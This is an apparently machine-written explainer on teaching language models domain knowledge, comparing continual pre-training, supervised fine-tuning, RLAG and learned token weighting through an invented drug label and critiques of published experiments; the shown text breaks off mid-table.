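# Continual pre-training and supervised fine-tuning as ways to teach a language model domain knowledge, and where each falls short

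## How new knowledge is trained into a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of text, and it stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights hold no information about events after training ended, such as a drug approval last month, and often rather little about specialised subjects that the collection covered thinly. Knowledge injection means changing the weights so that the model can use facts it did not have before, without having them supplied along with the question.

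The two standard ways to teach a language model domain knowledge are continual pre-training (CPT) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). CPT continues the model's original kind of training on documents from that domain. SFT trains the model on prompts paired with the answers it should give. Each method has a common criticism that depends on details of how training works.

### Predicting the next token

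A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Models learn facts in training because they need them to predict text well. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the author of *A Room of One's Own*. To predict how the sentence ends, a model must give "Virginia Woolf" a high probability. Answering questions works the same way. If the text so far contains the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by a cue for the answer, a well-trained model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then "Darwin" after "Charles".

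Training scores each prediction with the cross-entropy loss. For a single token this is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 3.9 when p is 0.02, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 0.05 when p is 0.95. An algorithm called gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Nobody has to label the text because, as lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) point out, the correct next word is already in it.

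### One drug label, two training sets

Take an invented drug, belvarone, and an invented label:

> Belvarone tablets treat chronic gout in adults. Start at 40 mg once daily, with food. In patients with severe kidney impairment (creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min), do not exceed 10 mg daily. The liver enzyme CYP3A4 breaks belvarone down. Do not combine belvarone with strong inhibitors of CYP3A4, which raise its level in the blood. Store the tablets below 25 °C in the original container.

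CPT trains on this passage as it stands. If the passage has N tokens x₁ to x_N, the loss is the average over all of them:

L_CPT = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for ordinary pre-training. Standard training multiplies every token's loss by the same factor, so the "10" in the kidney sentence counts as much as the "the" before "tablets". Token weighting varies the factor so that some tokens change the model's weights more than others.

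Tokens with equal weight in the loss can still affect training unequally. Cross-entropy pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token the model expects, such as "mg" after "10" on a drug label, therefore contributes almost nothing, while a surprising one contributes a lot. But many surprising tokens don't convey facts anyone needs. For example, it is also hard to predict that the label's last sentence will turn to storage.

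For SFT, somebody first has to turn the label into questions and answers:

| Question (the model reads it, the loss ignores it) | Answer (the loss counts it) |
|---|---|
| What is the starting dose of belvarone? | 40 mg once daily |
| What is the highest daily dose of belvarone when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min? | 10 mg |
| Which drugs must a patient not combine with belvarone? | Strong inhibitors of CYP3A4 |

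Write q for the question and a₁ to a_M for the tokens of its answer. The loss is then

L_SFT = −(1/M) Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | q, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

The usual reason for leaving the question out of the loss, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the model should learn to respond to prompts, and scoring it on the prompt tokens wastes training signal and can lead it to memorise prompts instead. A side effect for learning facts is that the model is trained to produce "10 mg" after a question about belvarone, but not to produce "belvarone" in any context.

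The two formulas are the same learning rule applied to different sets of tokens. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write them as one loss with a weight for prompt tokens and a weight for response tokens. Weights of 0 and 1 give SFT, and weights of 1 and 1 give the CPT loss on the same prompt-response pair. An experiment that compares CPT on documents with SFT on question-answer pairs therefore changes both the text and the set of tokens that count toward the loss, and a difference in the result could come from either.

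Chatterjee and colleagues varied the loss weights while holding the text fixed. They trained 525 models, covering every combination of five base models (1 to 8 billion parameters), three instruction datasets, and 35 settings of the two weights. Averaged over five benchmarks, the standard SFT setting was never the best in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and full weight on everything was best in one. The best setting beat standard SFT by a relative 6.5% or so. Some of that gain must come from choosing the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks used to measure it. The benchmarks also test general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, not newly taught facts, so the results are decent evidence that the weights affect general performance but weak evidence about their effect on knowledge injection.

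### What a clinician might ask

Suppose a model has trained on the belvarone label in one form or the other. Someone might then put four sorts of question to it:

- Direct: What is the highest daily dose of belvarone when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min?
- Reworded: How much belvarone can a patient take each day if their kidneys clear less than 30 mL of creatinine a minute?
- Applied: A patient with a creatinine clearance of 22 mL/min takes 20 mg of belvarone a day. Should the dose change?
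- Needing a second fact: Can a patient on belvarone take the antibiotic clarithromycin?

The direct question tests whether the model can recall a trained fact. A reworded version tests whether it recalls the fact itself and not just one wording of it. The applied question tests use, because the model has to infer that 22 is below the threshold and that 20 exceeds the limit. The clarithromycin question also tests use, because the model has to supply a fact the label never mentions, that clarithromycin is a strong inhibitor of CYP3A4. Papers in this area often refer to "coherent knowledge structures". In practice, this has to mean facts stored so that the model can combine, apply and explain them as well as recite them, and tests of use can check for that.

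Some failures would come entirely from what the question-writer left out. None of the three pairs mentions food, so a model trained only on them cannot learn that patients take belvarone with a meal.

### LoRA, forgetting and retrieval

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many of the experiments in this field use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded what the added matrices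 could hold. LoRA also did worse when it was applied only to the model's attention layers.

Forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or skills through later training. All of a model's knowledge shares the same weights, so a model that has just learned belvarone's dose may start to get another gout drug's dose wrong. A single accuracy figure can hide this because gains offset losses. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models on web pages from after each model's knowledge cutoff and counted changes question by question. On true-or-false questions about news from after the cutoff, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 went from wrong to right on 25.3% and from right to wrong on 13.1%, a net gain of 12.2 points. With only two options, some of the changes in both directions are surely due to guessing. Knowledge from before the cutoff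 also held up well, and five of the six models improved on it. Öncel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the data. About 60–70% of the web addresses in their crawls had appeared in earlier crawls, so training repeated old material, which would not happen with a folder of drug labels.

The evidence that LoRA reduces forgetting is mixed. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that LoRA caused clearly less forgetting than full fine-tuning when the new material was programming, but almost the same amount when it was mathematics and the rank was 256. Instruction data caused more forgetting than CPT with either method. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, though it could forget more at high learning rates. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tested knowledge injection directly and found no such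 advantage. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to answer 27% of the questions it had previously got wrong, with or without LoRA. It lost 46% of the answers it had previously got right under full fine-tuning and 50% under LoRA. With both methods, it finished with fewer correct answers than it started with.

The main alternative to training is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It searches a document collection when a question arrives and puts the relevant passages into the prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built the original system on Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words, and showed that swapping the collection updated the system's knowledge. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*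 (2026), RAG is now the default for companies whose models must answer questions about documents outside the training data. Its weak point is the search, because a model that receives the wrong passage will quote it. RAG is also a useful baseline for the two training methods. If a model fails the clarithromycin question with the belvarone label in its prompt, its failure after training doesn't show how well training stored the label.

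### Where the two methods come from

Neither method began as a way of adding facts. CPT goes back to what Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues called domain-adaptive pretraining in *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020). They further trained RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in masked words rather than predicting the next one, on text from one of four domains: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and product reviews. They then tested it on eight classification tasks, none of which required recalling a fact. The gains were largest where the domain was far from the original training text. The F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, rose from 63.0 to 75.4 for labelling why one computer science paper cites another, but stayed at 93.9 for sorting news by topic. Training on a domain unrelated to the task mostly lowered scores.

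SFT in its present form descends from instruction tuning. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) set out to train a model that follows instructions on tasks it has never seen. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, trained a 137-billion-parameter model on them, and tested it on types of task held out of training. Their model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. These 20 included all four sets of factual questions that the models had to answer from memory, even though FLAN's instruction training for that test contained no such question sets. Most likely, the training made facts already in the weights easier to retrieve. In models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same training worsened performance on unseen tasks.

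Developers now usually run CPT on the documents first, then SFT, and often add a stage that trains on preferences between answers. Öncel and colleagues ran this sequence on two of their models, and both kept their gains from CPT after SFT. The preference stage, direct preference optimisation, then reduced the gain in Llama-3.1-8B and increased it in OLMo2-7B.

### The two complaints as hypotheses

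The usual complaint about continual pre-training is dilution, meaning that the tokens that carry facts supply too small a share of a document's training signal for the model to learn them well. For example, the "10" in the belvarone label is one word in 65. The complaint about supervised fine-tuning is that it produces narrow recall, so the model can repeat the answers it trained on but has no connected knowledge to apply or reason from. Nie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use both complaints to justify their own method in *Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models*. Both are claims about causes that experiments can contradict, though people often repeat them as established.

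If dilution is the problem, giving extra weight to "40", "10" and "CYP3A4", with the label otherwise unchanged, should clearly improve the model's answers. There would be evidence against dilution if the extra weight made no difference, or if rewriting the label in several ways fixed the problem while every token kept the same weight. The strongest evidence against it would be a model that reliably completes the label's own sentence with "10" but still cannot answer the direct question, because that model has already learned the token and more weight on it would not help.

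If the criticism of SFT is right, a model trained only on the three question-answer pairs should be better at recalling the facts than at using them. The criticism would be wrong if that model handled the applied question and the clarithromycin question about as well as the same model does with the label in its prompt. If CPT left an equally wide gap between recall and use, the gap would be real, but it would be unlikely to come from anything specific to question-answer pairs.

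High scores after SFT also need careful interpretation. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested three 7-billion-parameter models on four-option questions about events of 2024, each requiring more than one piece of information. Mistral-7B scored 27.6% before further training, 32.0% after CPT, 65.4% with RAG and 81.3% after SFT. The SFT score doesn't settle the complaint against SFT, because the model had practised on questions of the same format about the same set of events and picked its answers through an added classification layer that the other versions lacked. Yang and colleagues warn that SFT can mix up gaining knowledge with adapting to the form of the answers. A control model that had practised the same format on unrelated events would have shown how much of the 81.3% was knowledge. They also generated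 each question from a single chunk of 200 tokens, so the pieces to be combined were close together in the source, which makes them easier to connect than a drug label and a fact about an antibiotic. The CPT score is doubtful too, because they trained with LoRA at rank 16 on only part of the attention layers, the kind of placement that did worse in Thinking Machines' tests.

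## A comparison in medicine, law, astronomy and current events

Nie and colleagues, who cite both complaints to justify their own method, compared CPT and SFT in four domains. They trained each of three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.2-3B) in four ways: SFT, CPT, CPT followed by SFT, and their own method, reinforcement learning from augmented generation (RLAG). The models then answered multiple-choice questions and, except on current events, explained the answers they got right.

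RLAG had the highest accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and domain. Whether this supports either complaint depends on how RLAG differs from the other methods, and it does not differ in how it weights individual tokens.

### The questions and the documents

The medical questions come from MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues collected from US medical licensing exams (USMLE) and practice exams for *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). One describes a man who recently had unprotected sex and has pain on urination, white cells in his urine and a negative culture, and asks for the cause. To answer "Chlamydia trachomatis", a model has to match these findings to facts about the infection, so the question tests more than recall. The dataset comes with 18 textbooks. Two doctors checked a sample of 100 questions and found enough evidence in the books to answer 88.

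The law questions are from the US bar exam. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, had a law student find a supporting passage for each question, and mixed these "gold" passages into a pool of about 857,000 passages, mostly paragraphs from court decisions. Nie and colleagues report that their legal collection has 93.1 million tokens. This must be the whole pool, because the gold passages alone total less than 0.2 million tokens.

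For astronomy, Nie and colleagues used the astronomy questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and collected Wikipedia text by searching for keywords from astronomy questions. They had other AI models write the training questions. For current events, they took Wikipedia text on US events of 2024–2025, the 2025 German election and the 2024 Olympics, and had GPT-4 Turbo write questions about each five-line segment. Current events is the only one of the four domains where most of the facts were clearly new to the models. The law questions, for example, also appear in a public training set that accompanies MMLU, so the models may have already trained on them.

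These are the accuracy figures for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Domain | Document tokens | Training / test questions | Base | SFT | CPT | CPT then SFT | RLAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (USMLE) | 17.3 million | 10,178 / 1,273 | 27.6 | 32.2 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 34.8 |
| Law (BarExamQA) | 93.1 million | 954 / 117 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Astronomy (MMLU) | 3.1 million | 2,000 / 152 | 46.7 | 49.3 | 48.7 | 48.0 | 51.3 |
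| Current events | 51,500 | 1,300 / 162 | 30.2 | 34.0 | 29.6 | 35.8 | 54.9 |

### What the accuracy figures measure

Nie and colleagues did not have the models in this test choose a letter. They appended each option to the question in turn, computed the log-probability of the option's tokens, and counted the most probable option as the model's answer. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out that this kind of score reflects how common an option's wording is as well as how likely it is to be the answer. A common expression can therefore score higher than a rare drug name regardless of the question. The model also cannot compare the options, because it sees only one at a time.

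Models can score much higher when they see all the answer options together. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B got 65.4% on MMLU when it saw all the options and picked a letter, but 41.9% when they scored each option's text separately. In *From Small to Large* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger model, got 94.7% on MedQA with the options and 76.5% when it had to write the answer without them.

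How close 27.6% is to guessing depends on the number of options. Jin and colleagues describe a four-option version of MedQA, for which chance is 25%, but *Counting Clues* (2025) uses a five-option version. The example questions that Nie and colleagues print have five options, so chance in their test is probably 20%. The base model scored better than that, though not by much, and the scoring method probably missed a good part of the model's medical knowledge.

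The test is scored on the probability a model gives the right answer's text straight after the question. SFT trains the model to make that probability high, while CPT does not. Some of SFT's 4.6-point gain on medicine may therefore come from adapting to the test format, a problem Yang and colleagues also warned about in their multi-hop experiment.

Several of the differences are also too small to interpret. The law test has 117 questions, so the standard error of each score is about 4.5 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B got 46 questions right before training, 44 after SFT, 41 after CPT and 49 after RLAG. Nie and colleagues attribute CPT's result to catastrophic forgetting caused by the vast legal collection, but the fall is five questions, and they report no separate measurement of forgetting. RLAG came first on law with all three models, so its lead is less likely to be luck, but the size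 of that lead is very uncertain.

Even a perfect method might not raise scores much on this test. When Zheng and colleagues put the gold passage in the prompt of an earlier Llama model of the same size, its score rose by only 20%. Much of the difficulty is in applying the law to the facts, even when the model has the right passage.

The medical test is large enough that the standard error is about 1.3 points. RLAG's 7.2-point gain over the base model is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but its 1.5-point lead over CPT followed by SFT could easily be chance. With Llama-3.2-3B, plain SFT scored slightly higher than RLAG on medicine, 30.2% to 29.7%.

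RLAG's lead was much larger on current events, where it got 89 of the 162 questions right and the next best method got 58. CPT got 48, one fewer than the untrained model.

### Explaining a correct answer

Nie and colleagues followed each correct answer with "Explain your answer. Why?" to test whether the models had learned more than the answers. GPT-4 Turbo and Grok-3 then judged whether the explanation was correct and logical. The explanation score is the percentage of all test questions that received an accepted explanation, so it cannot exceed accuracy.

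On law, GPT-4 Turbo's score for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 38.5% to 26.5% after SFT. Accuracy hardly moved, so nearly all of the fall came from answers that the model still got right but could no longer explain. Converted back into questions, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on law were:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: explained / correct | Qwen2-7B: explained / correct | Llama-3.2-3B: explained / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
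| None | 45 / 46 | 38 / 40 | 30 / 40 |
| SFT | 31 / 44 | 23 / 37 | 25 / 39 |
| CPT | 32 / 41 | 38 / 41 | 19 / 33 |
| CPT then SFT | 31 / 43 | 25 / 40 | 23 / 35 |
| RLAG | 42 / 49 | 41 / 47 | 30 / 43 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model to map questions to answers without robust reasoning. For both Llama models, however, CPT did about as much damage as SFT, even though it used no question-answer pairs. Only the Qwen2-7B results fit their conclusion, and those depend on the judge. After SFT, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 23 of Qwen2-7B's 37 explanations, while Grok-3 accepted 36.

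The base model's 45 out of 46 also weakens the complaint that SFT fails to build connected knowledge. The model could explain nearly every answer it got right before fine-tuning, which suggests that SFT damaged an existing ability. The model may have forgotten how to explain its answers, or five passes over bare answers may have taught it to stop elaborating. The score can't distinguish these possibilities from a real lack of understanding.

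The medical results are somewhat better evidence for narrow recall. SFT raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 4.6 points but its explanation score by only 0.7, so most of the net gain in correct answers came without an acceptable explanation. But CPT had a similar effect, raising accuracy by 1.6 points and lowering the explanation score by 0.9. RLAG raised accuracy by 7.2 points and the explanation score by 6.2, its most impressive result outside current events.

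These results depend on how reliable the judges were. They saw the question, the answer and the explanation, but had no textbook or legal passage to check them against, and a plausible justification is easier to write once the right answer has been given. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to bar-exam questions. It gave models relevant legal text and used a separate model to check whether the text supported their reasoning. Before EvidenceRL training, only 32.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers passed. The two tests measure different things, since an explanation can be sound without following from one particular passage, but the gap between 32.8% and 45 out of 46 suggests that the chatbot judges were lenient. Explaining one answer is also an indirect test of connected knowledge. Questions that require a model to combine two trained facts, which other researchers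 have tried in biomedicine, test it more directly.

### How RLAG works

RLAG trains on documents and multiple-choice questions together but doesn't use the answer key. For example, the options for the question about the highest daily dose of belvarone when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min might be 10, 20, 40 and 80 mg.

First, a search system finds passages relevant to the question, here the drug label. The model scores the options twice, once with the passages in the prompt and once without. It prefers "10 mg" with the label but might prefer "40 mg" without it. Nie and colleagues call these choices the augmented generation and the naive generation, although the model only ranks the options it is given and doesn't generate them. Here q denotes the question, Z the set of passages, a⁺ the choice made with them and a⁻ the choice made without them.

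Next, RLAG computes three quantities that it calls rewards, in which vertical bars stand for the number of tokens:

- Knowledge reward: r_z = Σ (β_z / |z|) log p(z), summed over the passages z in Z
- Augmented generation reward: r_c = (β / |a⁺|) log p(a⁺ | q, Z)
- Naive generation reward: r_l = (β / |a⁻|) log p(a⁻ | q)

It then combines them into one loss:

L = −log σ(r_z + r_c − r_l − γ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

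Gradient descent on this loss makes the label's text more probable, makes "10 mg" more probable when the label is in the prompt, and makes "40 mg" less probable when it isn't. The margin γ keeps the training signal strong after the preferred side scores higher than the other. When the two choices differ, RLAG sets β_z to 0.2 and β to 0.5. When they agree, the comparison carries no information, so RLAG sets β_z to 0.5 and β to 0 and trains on the passages alone. After two updates on each batch of questions, the updated model makes the choices for the next batch. This is closer to preference optimisation than to reinforcement learning as most people use the term, because the model never writes its own answers to be scored by a reward.

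Oddly, no part of the loss directly raises the probability of "10 mg" without the label, which is what the test requires. Nie and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why it should rise anyway. They treat the probability of the right answer as the probability that the question brings the relevant passage to mind, times the probability of the right answer given that passage:

p(a⁺ | q) ≈ Σ p(z | q) p(a⁺ | q, z), summed over the passages z in Z

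The second factor is already high, so RLAG is meant to raise the first by making the passage more probable in general. The derivation assumes that training on the passage changes no other probability in the formula. But this can't be true of a network that stores everything in the same weights, so the derivation explains why RLAG might work but doesn't prove that it must.

Nie and colleagues also clip two of the rewards, replacing r_c with min(r_c, ε₁) and r_l with max(r_l, ε₂). Making a⁺ more probable then lowers the loss only up to a point, as does making a⁻ less probable. Without the second limit, the model could keep lowering the loss by making "40 mg" ever less likely, which would teach it nothing more about the drug.

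### Removing parts of RLAG

Nie and colleagues tested the parts of RLAG by changing one at a time in Llama-3.1-8B. Without clipping, accuracy fell from 34.8% to 30.5% on medicine and from 41.9% to 35.0% on law, but rose slightly on astronomy. Removing the margin or fixing the values of β_z and β lowered accuracy in all three domains. They ran each version only once. On law, every altered version scored between 32.5% and 36.8%, worse than the model without further training. Either RLAG needs all its parts and careful tuning to improve accuracy on law, or a fair amount of its lead there is due to chance.

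Another version took a⁺ from the answer key, so it was always the correct option, regardless of what the model would have chosen with the passages in view. Medical accuracy fell to 31.0%, and the share of questions with an accepted explanation fell from 32.4% to 4.2%. When asked to explain a correct answer about malaria, the model wrote that it couldn't provide a diagnosis. In another case, it wrote that its own correct answer was wrong and that none of the options was right.

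Nie and colleagues take this to mean that models given the answers learn them without learning to reason. If so, ordinary SFT, which also trains on the correct answers, should have had a similar result, yet its explanation score on medicine was 26.9%. The collapse also did not happen elsewhere. With the answer key, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 34 of 41 explanations on law, and the explanation score on astronomy was slightly higher than with normal RLAG. A more likely cause is that the answer key and the preference loss interacted in a way that made the medical training run go wrong. For the Llama models, Nie and colleagues set the margin γ to 8 on medicine and 0.8 in the other domains, so the loss pushed much harder on medicine, but they report no run that tests this explanation.

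The premise that SFT memorises still has support in this line of research. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) also gives it as the reason for using reinforcement learning to teach new facts.

### What RLAG changes compared with CPT

RLAG's knowledge reward averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a passage, so it weights them equally, as CPT does. When the model's two choices agree, this is the only reward left. If RLAG has retrieved five passages with an average log-probability of −2 per token, and γ is 0.8, the quantity inside σ is 0.5 × 5 × (−2) − 0.8 = −5.8. The loss then changes by 0.997 for each unit of change in the reward, so the update is almost identical to a CPT step on those five passages.

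RLAG does change which passages the model trains on. On law, it used the gold passages that came with the training questions, roughly 125,000 tokens. CPT used the whole pool of 93.1 million tokens, and those passages make up about 0.1% of it. Relevant passages are scarce in that pool, but selecting better documents would deal with that scarcity, which is a separate problem from the dilution of important tokens within a passage.

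The current-events collection is only about as long as a short novel, so there was little to select from, and the obvious difference between the methods is the amount of training. CPT cut the text into about 200 pieces of 256 tokens and processed them in batches of 128, so five passes updated the weights only about 10 times. RLAG made about 60 updates. It also retrieved up to 1,000 tokens of text for each of 1,300 training questions, so one pass over the questions could show the model the equivalent of 25 copies of the collection. For Llama-3.1-8B, RLAG took 8 GPU-hours on current events, against 0.3 for CPT and 1 for CPT followed by SFT. On medicine, the figures were 34, 4 and 10. On law, CPT took longer than RLAG, at 27 GPU-hours against 9, because the pool of text was huge.

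Ten updates are very few for learning several hundred new facts, so CPT's failure on current events is weak evidence against CPT. SFT gained only a little there because it trained only on questions and answers, which came from the same articles as the test questions but generally covered other facts. SFT therefore didn't teach the model most of the facts it was tested on.

Two further runs would have made the 19-point lead much easier to interpret. One is CPT on the same retrieved passages for as many updates as RLAG. If it had scored near 55%, the preference part of RLAG would have added little. The other is the model without further training but with the passages in its prompt, which would have shown how many of the 162 questions it could answer when it had the text. Unlike CPT and SFT, RLAG also trains the model to lower the probability of wrong options, which helps directly in a test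 that compares option probabilities.

The published formulas for the SFT and CPT losses omit the logarithm, giving −p instead of the standard −log p. This is probably a misprint. If the training code had followed these formulas, a token's effect on the weights would have been proportional to the probability the model already gave it, and both baselines would have learned surprising facts very slowly.

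None of the runs weights some tokens in a document more heavily than others while keeping the text and amount of training the same. Other researchers have done this with news articles, and their experiments can test the dilution claim in a way that comparing CPT with RLAG cannot.

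## Learning which tokens in a news article matter

Hu, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) make the dilution argument in *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models*. They tried to keep a question-answering model up to date by training it on a stream of articles, but ordinary training barely improved its answers to questions about those articles. They suspected that the training signal from the tokens carrying facts was diluted by the signal from many more tokens that no model could have predicted.

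### How unpredictable words could drown out facts

In their example, a slightly outdated model reads that the UK prime minister is Rishi Sunak, and the next sentence begins with "Reports". The model may already assign "Rishi" a fairly high probability, because Sunak was a well-known politician before taking office. The loss on that token is then small, and so is its gradient, the change to the weights that would make the token more probable. "Reports" always has a low probability, because a new sentence can begin in so many ways. Training therefore changes the weights more for "Reports" than for "Rishi", although nobody will ask the model about "Reports".

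Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Only a few of an article's tokens carry the facts that people will ask about.
2. Training pushes hardest on surprising tokens, and facts are often less surprising than filler.
3. Each training step adds up the gradients of all the tokens, so most of the step comes from filler.
4. The model therefore learns little that helps it answer questions, and would learn more if the fact tokens had larger weights.

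To see how large the effect could be, take an invented passage of 100 tokens. Five carry facts and have a probability of 0.30 each, 25 are unpredictable filler at 0.05, and 70 are easy tokens at 0.95. The gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, which gives these totals:

| Tokens | Number | 1 − p for each | Total | Share, equal weights | Share, facts weighted tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
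| Facts | 5 | 0.70 | 3.50 | 11% | 56% |
| Unpredictable filler | 25 | 0.95 | 23.75 | 77% | 38% |
| Easy tokens | 70 | 0.05 | 3.50 | 11% | 6% |

The trouble comes from filler that stays hard to predict. People often blame words like "the" for outweighing the facts, but in this example all 70 easy tokens together contribute no more than the five facts do.

These sums are only a rough guide, because gradients are vectors and different tokens change the weights in different directions. If the 25 filler gradients were at right angles to each other, their combined length would be 4.75 rather than 23.75. A filler gradient at right angles to the one for "Rishi" doesn't slow the learning of "Rishi", but it does change other things in the model. A higher learning rate would teach the fact faster, but it would also enlarge those other changes, and at some point they would damage the model. A more sensible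 complaint is therefore that weighting tokens equally limits how much a model can learn about facts before the side effects become too large.

The first two premises also depend on the text. In *Knowledgeable Salient Span Mask for Enhancing Language Models as Knowledge Base* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2022), three PhD students labelled every token in 200 samples of factual text, marking a token as carrying knowledge if deleting it would make the fact hard to recover. They marked 58% of the tokens in one set and 64% in the other, so facts were not scarce. These tokens were also harder to predict. In the first set, RoBERTa filled in 14.9% of them correctly when they were masked, compared with 55.1% of the others. Since harder tokens generally have larger gradients, training on this text would already favour the facts.

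A news article contains more filler than sentences picked for stating facts do, and Hu and colleagues use a much narrower standard, caring only about tokens that help with likely questions. Still, "Rishi" is a convenient example, because a famous politician's name would surprise the model less than the dose of a drug it has never encountered. If the five facts in the table had a probability of 0.01, their share would rise to 15%.

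### Learning the weights from questions

Hu and colleagues' method, Context-aware Meta-learned Loss Scaling (CaMeLS), trains a second, small language model to set how much each token counts. Training this small model requires documents with questions and answers about them. Suppose one document is the belvarone label, and the question is what the highest daily dose is in severe kidney impairment.

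The weighting model first reads the label and gives every token a weight. A small question-answering model then takes one gradient step on the label, with the loss on each token multiplied by its weight. This is the inner update. Next, the updated model answers the question without the label in its prompt, and its performance gives the outer loss:

L_outer = −log p_new(answer | question) + 0.1 × L_loc

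L_loc measures how much the update changed the model's predictions on unrelated web text. Gradient descent on the outer loss then adjusts the weighting model by tracing each weight's effect through the inner update. If a larger weight on "10" would have made "10 mg" a more probable answer, the weighting model learns to give such tokens larger weights. Hu and colleagues ran six inner updates in a row on six documents before computing the outer loss, because the weights have to work over a long stream.

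Once trained, the weighting model can process new documents without any questions about them. It has only 82 million parameters, and using it added about 1% to the time a larger model, GPT-2 XL, took to train on each article.

Hu and colleagues tested CaMeLS on three streams: 1,665 news articles of about 510 tokens each, 1,170 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 150, and 3,001 *New York Times* paragraphs of about 80. The models, which had already practised answering questions from the same datasets, trained on a stream and then answered questions about it. The comparison methods were equal weights, training only on "salient spans" such as names and dates, and TF-IDF weights, which multiply a word's frequency in a document by a measure of its rarity in other documents. Each method had its own tuned learning rate; otherwise, equal weights might have lost only because the steps were the wrong size.

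CaMeLS beat all of them on all three streams. Salient spans and TF-IDF did better than equal weights, which gave many of the models no significant improvement. The weighting model had learned from a tiny question-answering model, but its weights also worked for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that token weights can matter, but its models date from 2019 to 2021 and are very weak by current standards, so it doesn't show how much a modern model would gain.

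The learned weights fell mostly into two groups, high and low, and rounding them to two values barely affected performance. Numbers and proper nouns most often had high weights, but a simple rule that favours them doesn't work. When Hu and colleagues gave each token the average weight for its part of speech, or a random weight from tokens with the same part of speech, the models either did worse than with equal weights or did not improve significantly. Which numbers should get high weights depends on the context.

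### What else CaMeLS might be fixing

Part of the gain may come from preserving the model's ability to answer in the expected form, rather than from reducing dilution. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL after every 200 news articles and found that with equal token weights, even at the best learning rate for that method, its answers gradually got worse as it trained on more articles. They improved only after further training on question answering. Equal-weight training had evidently stored some facts but made the model worse at answering in the expected form. CaMeLS avoids this problem because its outer loss rewards token weights that leave the model able to answer questions. The extra question-answering training didn't close the whole gap, so format can't account for all of the gain.

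CaMeLS also needs sample questions, which give it information that equal weighting lacks. The weights therefore reflect partly which tokens carry facts and partly which topics the sample questions cover. If none of the training questions about drug labels are about storage, the weighting model learns that "25 °C" is unimportant, and the answering model may never learn it. The answering model would then be unable to tell a pharmacist how to store the drug.

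Hu and colleagues partly address this objection with a transfer test. Weights learned on one dataset usually beat the baselines on the other two, even though the texts differed. But all three datasets consist mainly of short questions with short factual answers, so the test doesn't show how well the weights work when people want a different kind of information.

### Giving all the weight to the answer

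The best evidence for dilution comes from *Train-Attention* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2024). Its method resembles CaMeLS but uses larger models, with a 1.1-billion-parameter model to weight the tokens and Llama-2-7B as the learner. Seo, Lee and Yeo collected 500 facts that the learner got wrong and 500 that it got right. For each fact to be learned, the learner trained on one Wikipedia passage, averaging 113 tokens. It then had to complete a short sentence about the fact, such as "Lochinvar is a", where the right answer is "castle".

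The model went through the passages 30 times, with LoRA on a compressed copy of its weights. Seo and colleagues also ran an "oracle" version, in which the answer token in each passage had a weight of 1 and every other token had a weight of 0. They report the best result from the 30 passes:

| Token weights | New facts recalled | Pass with the best result | Old facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
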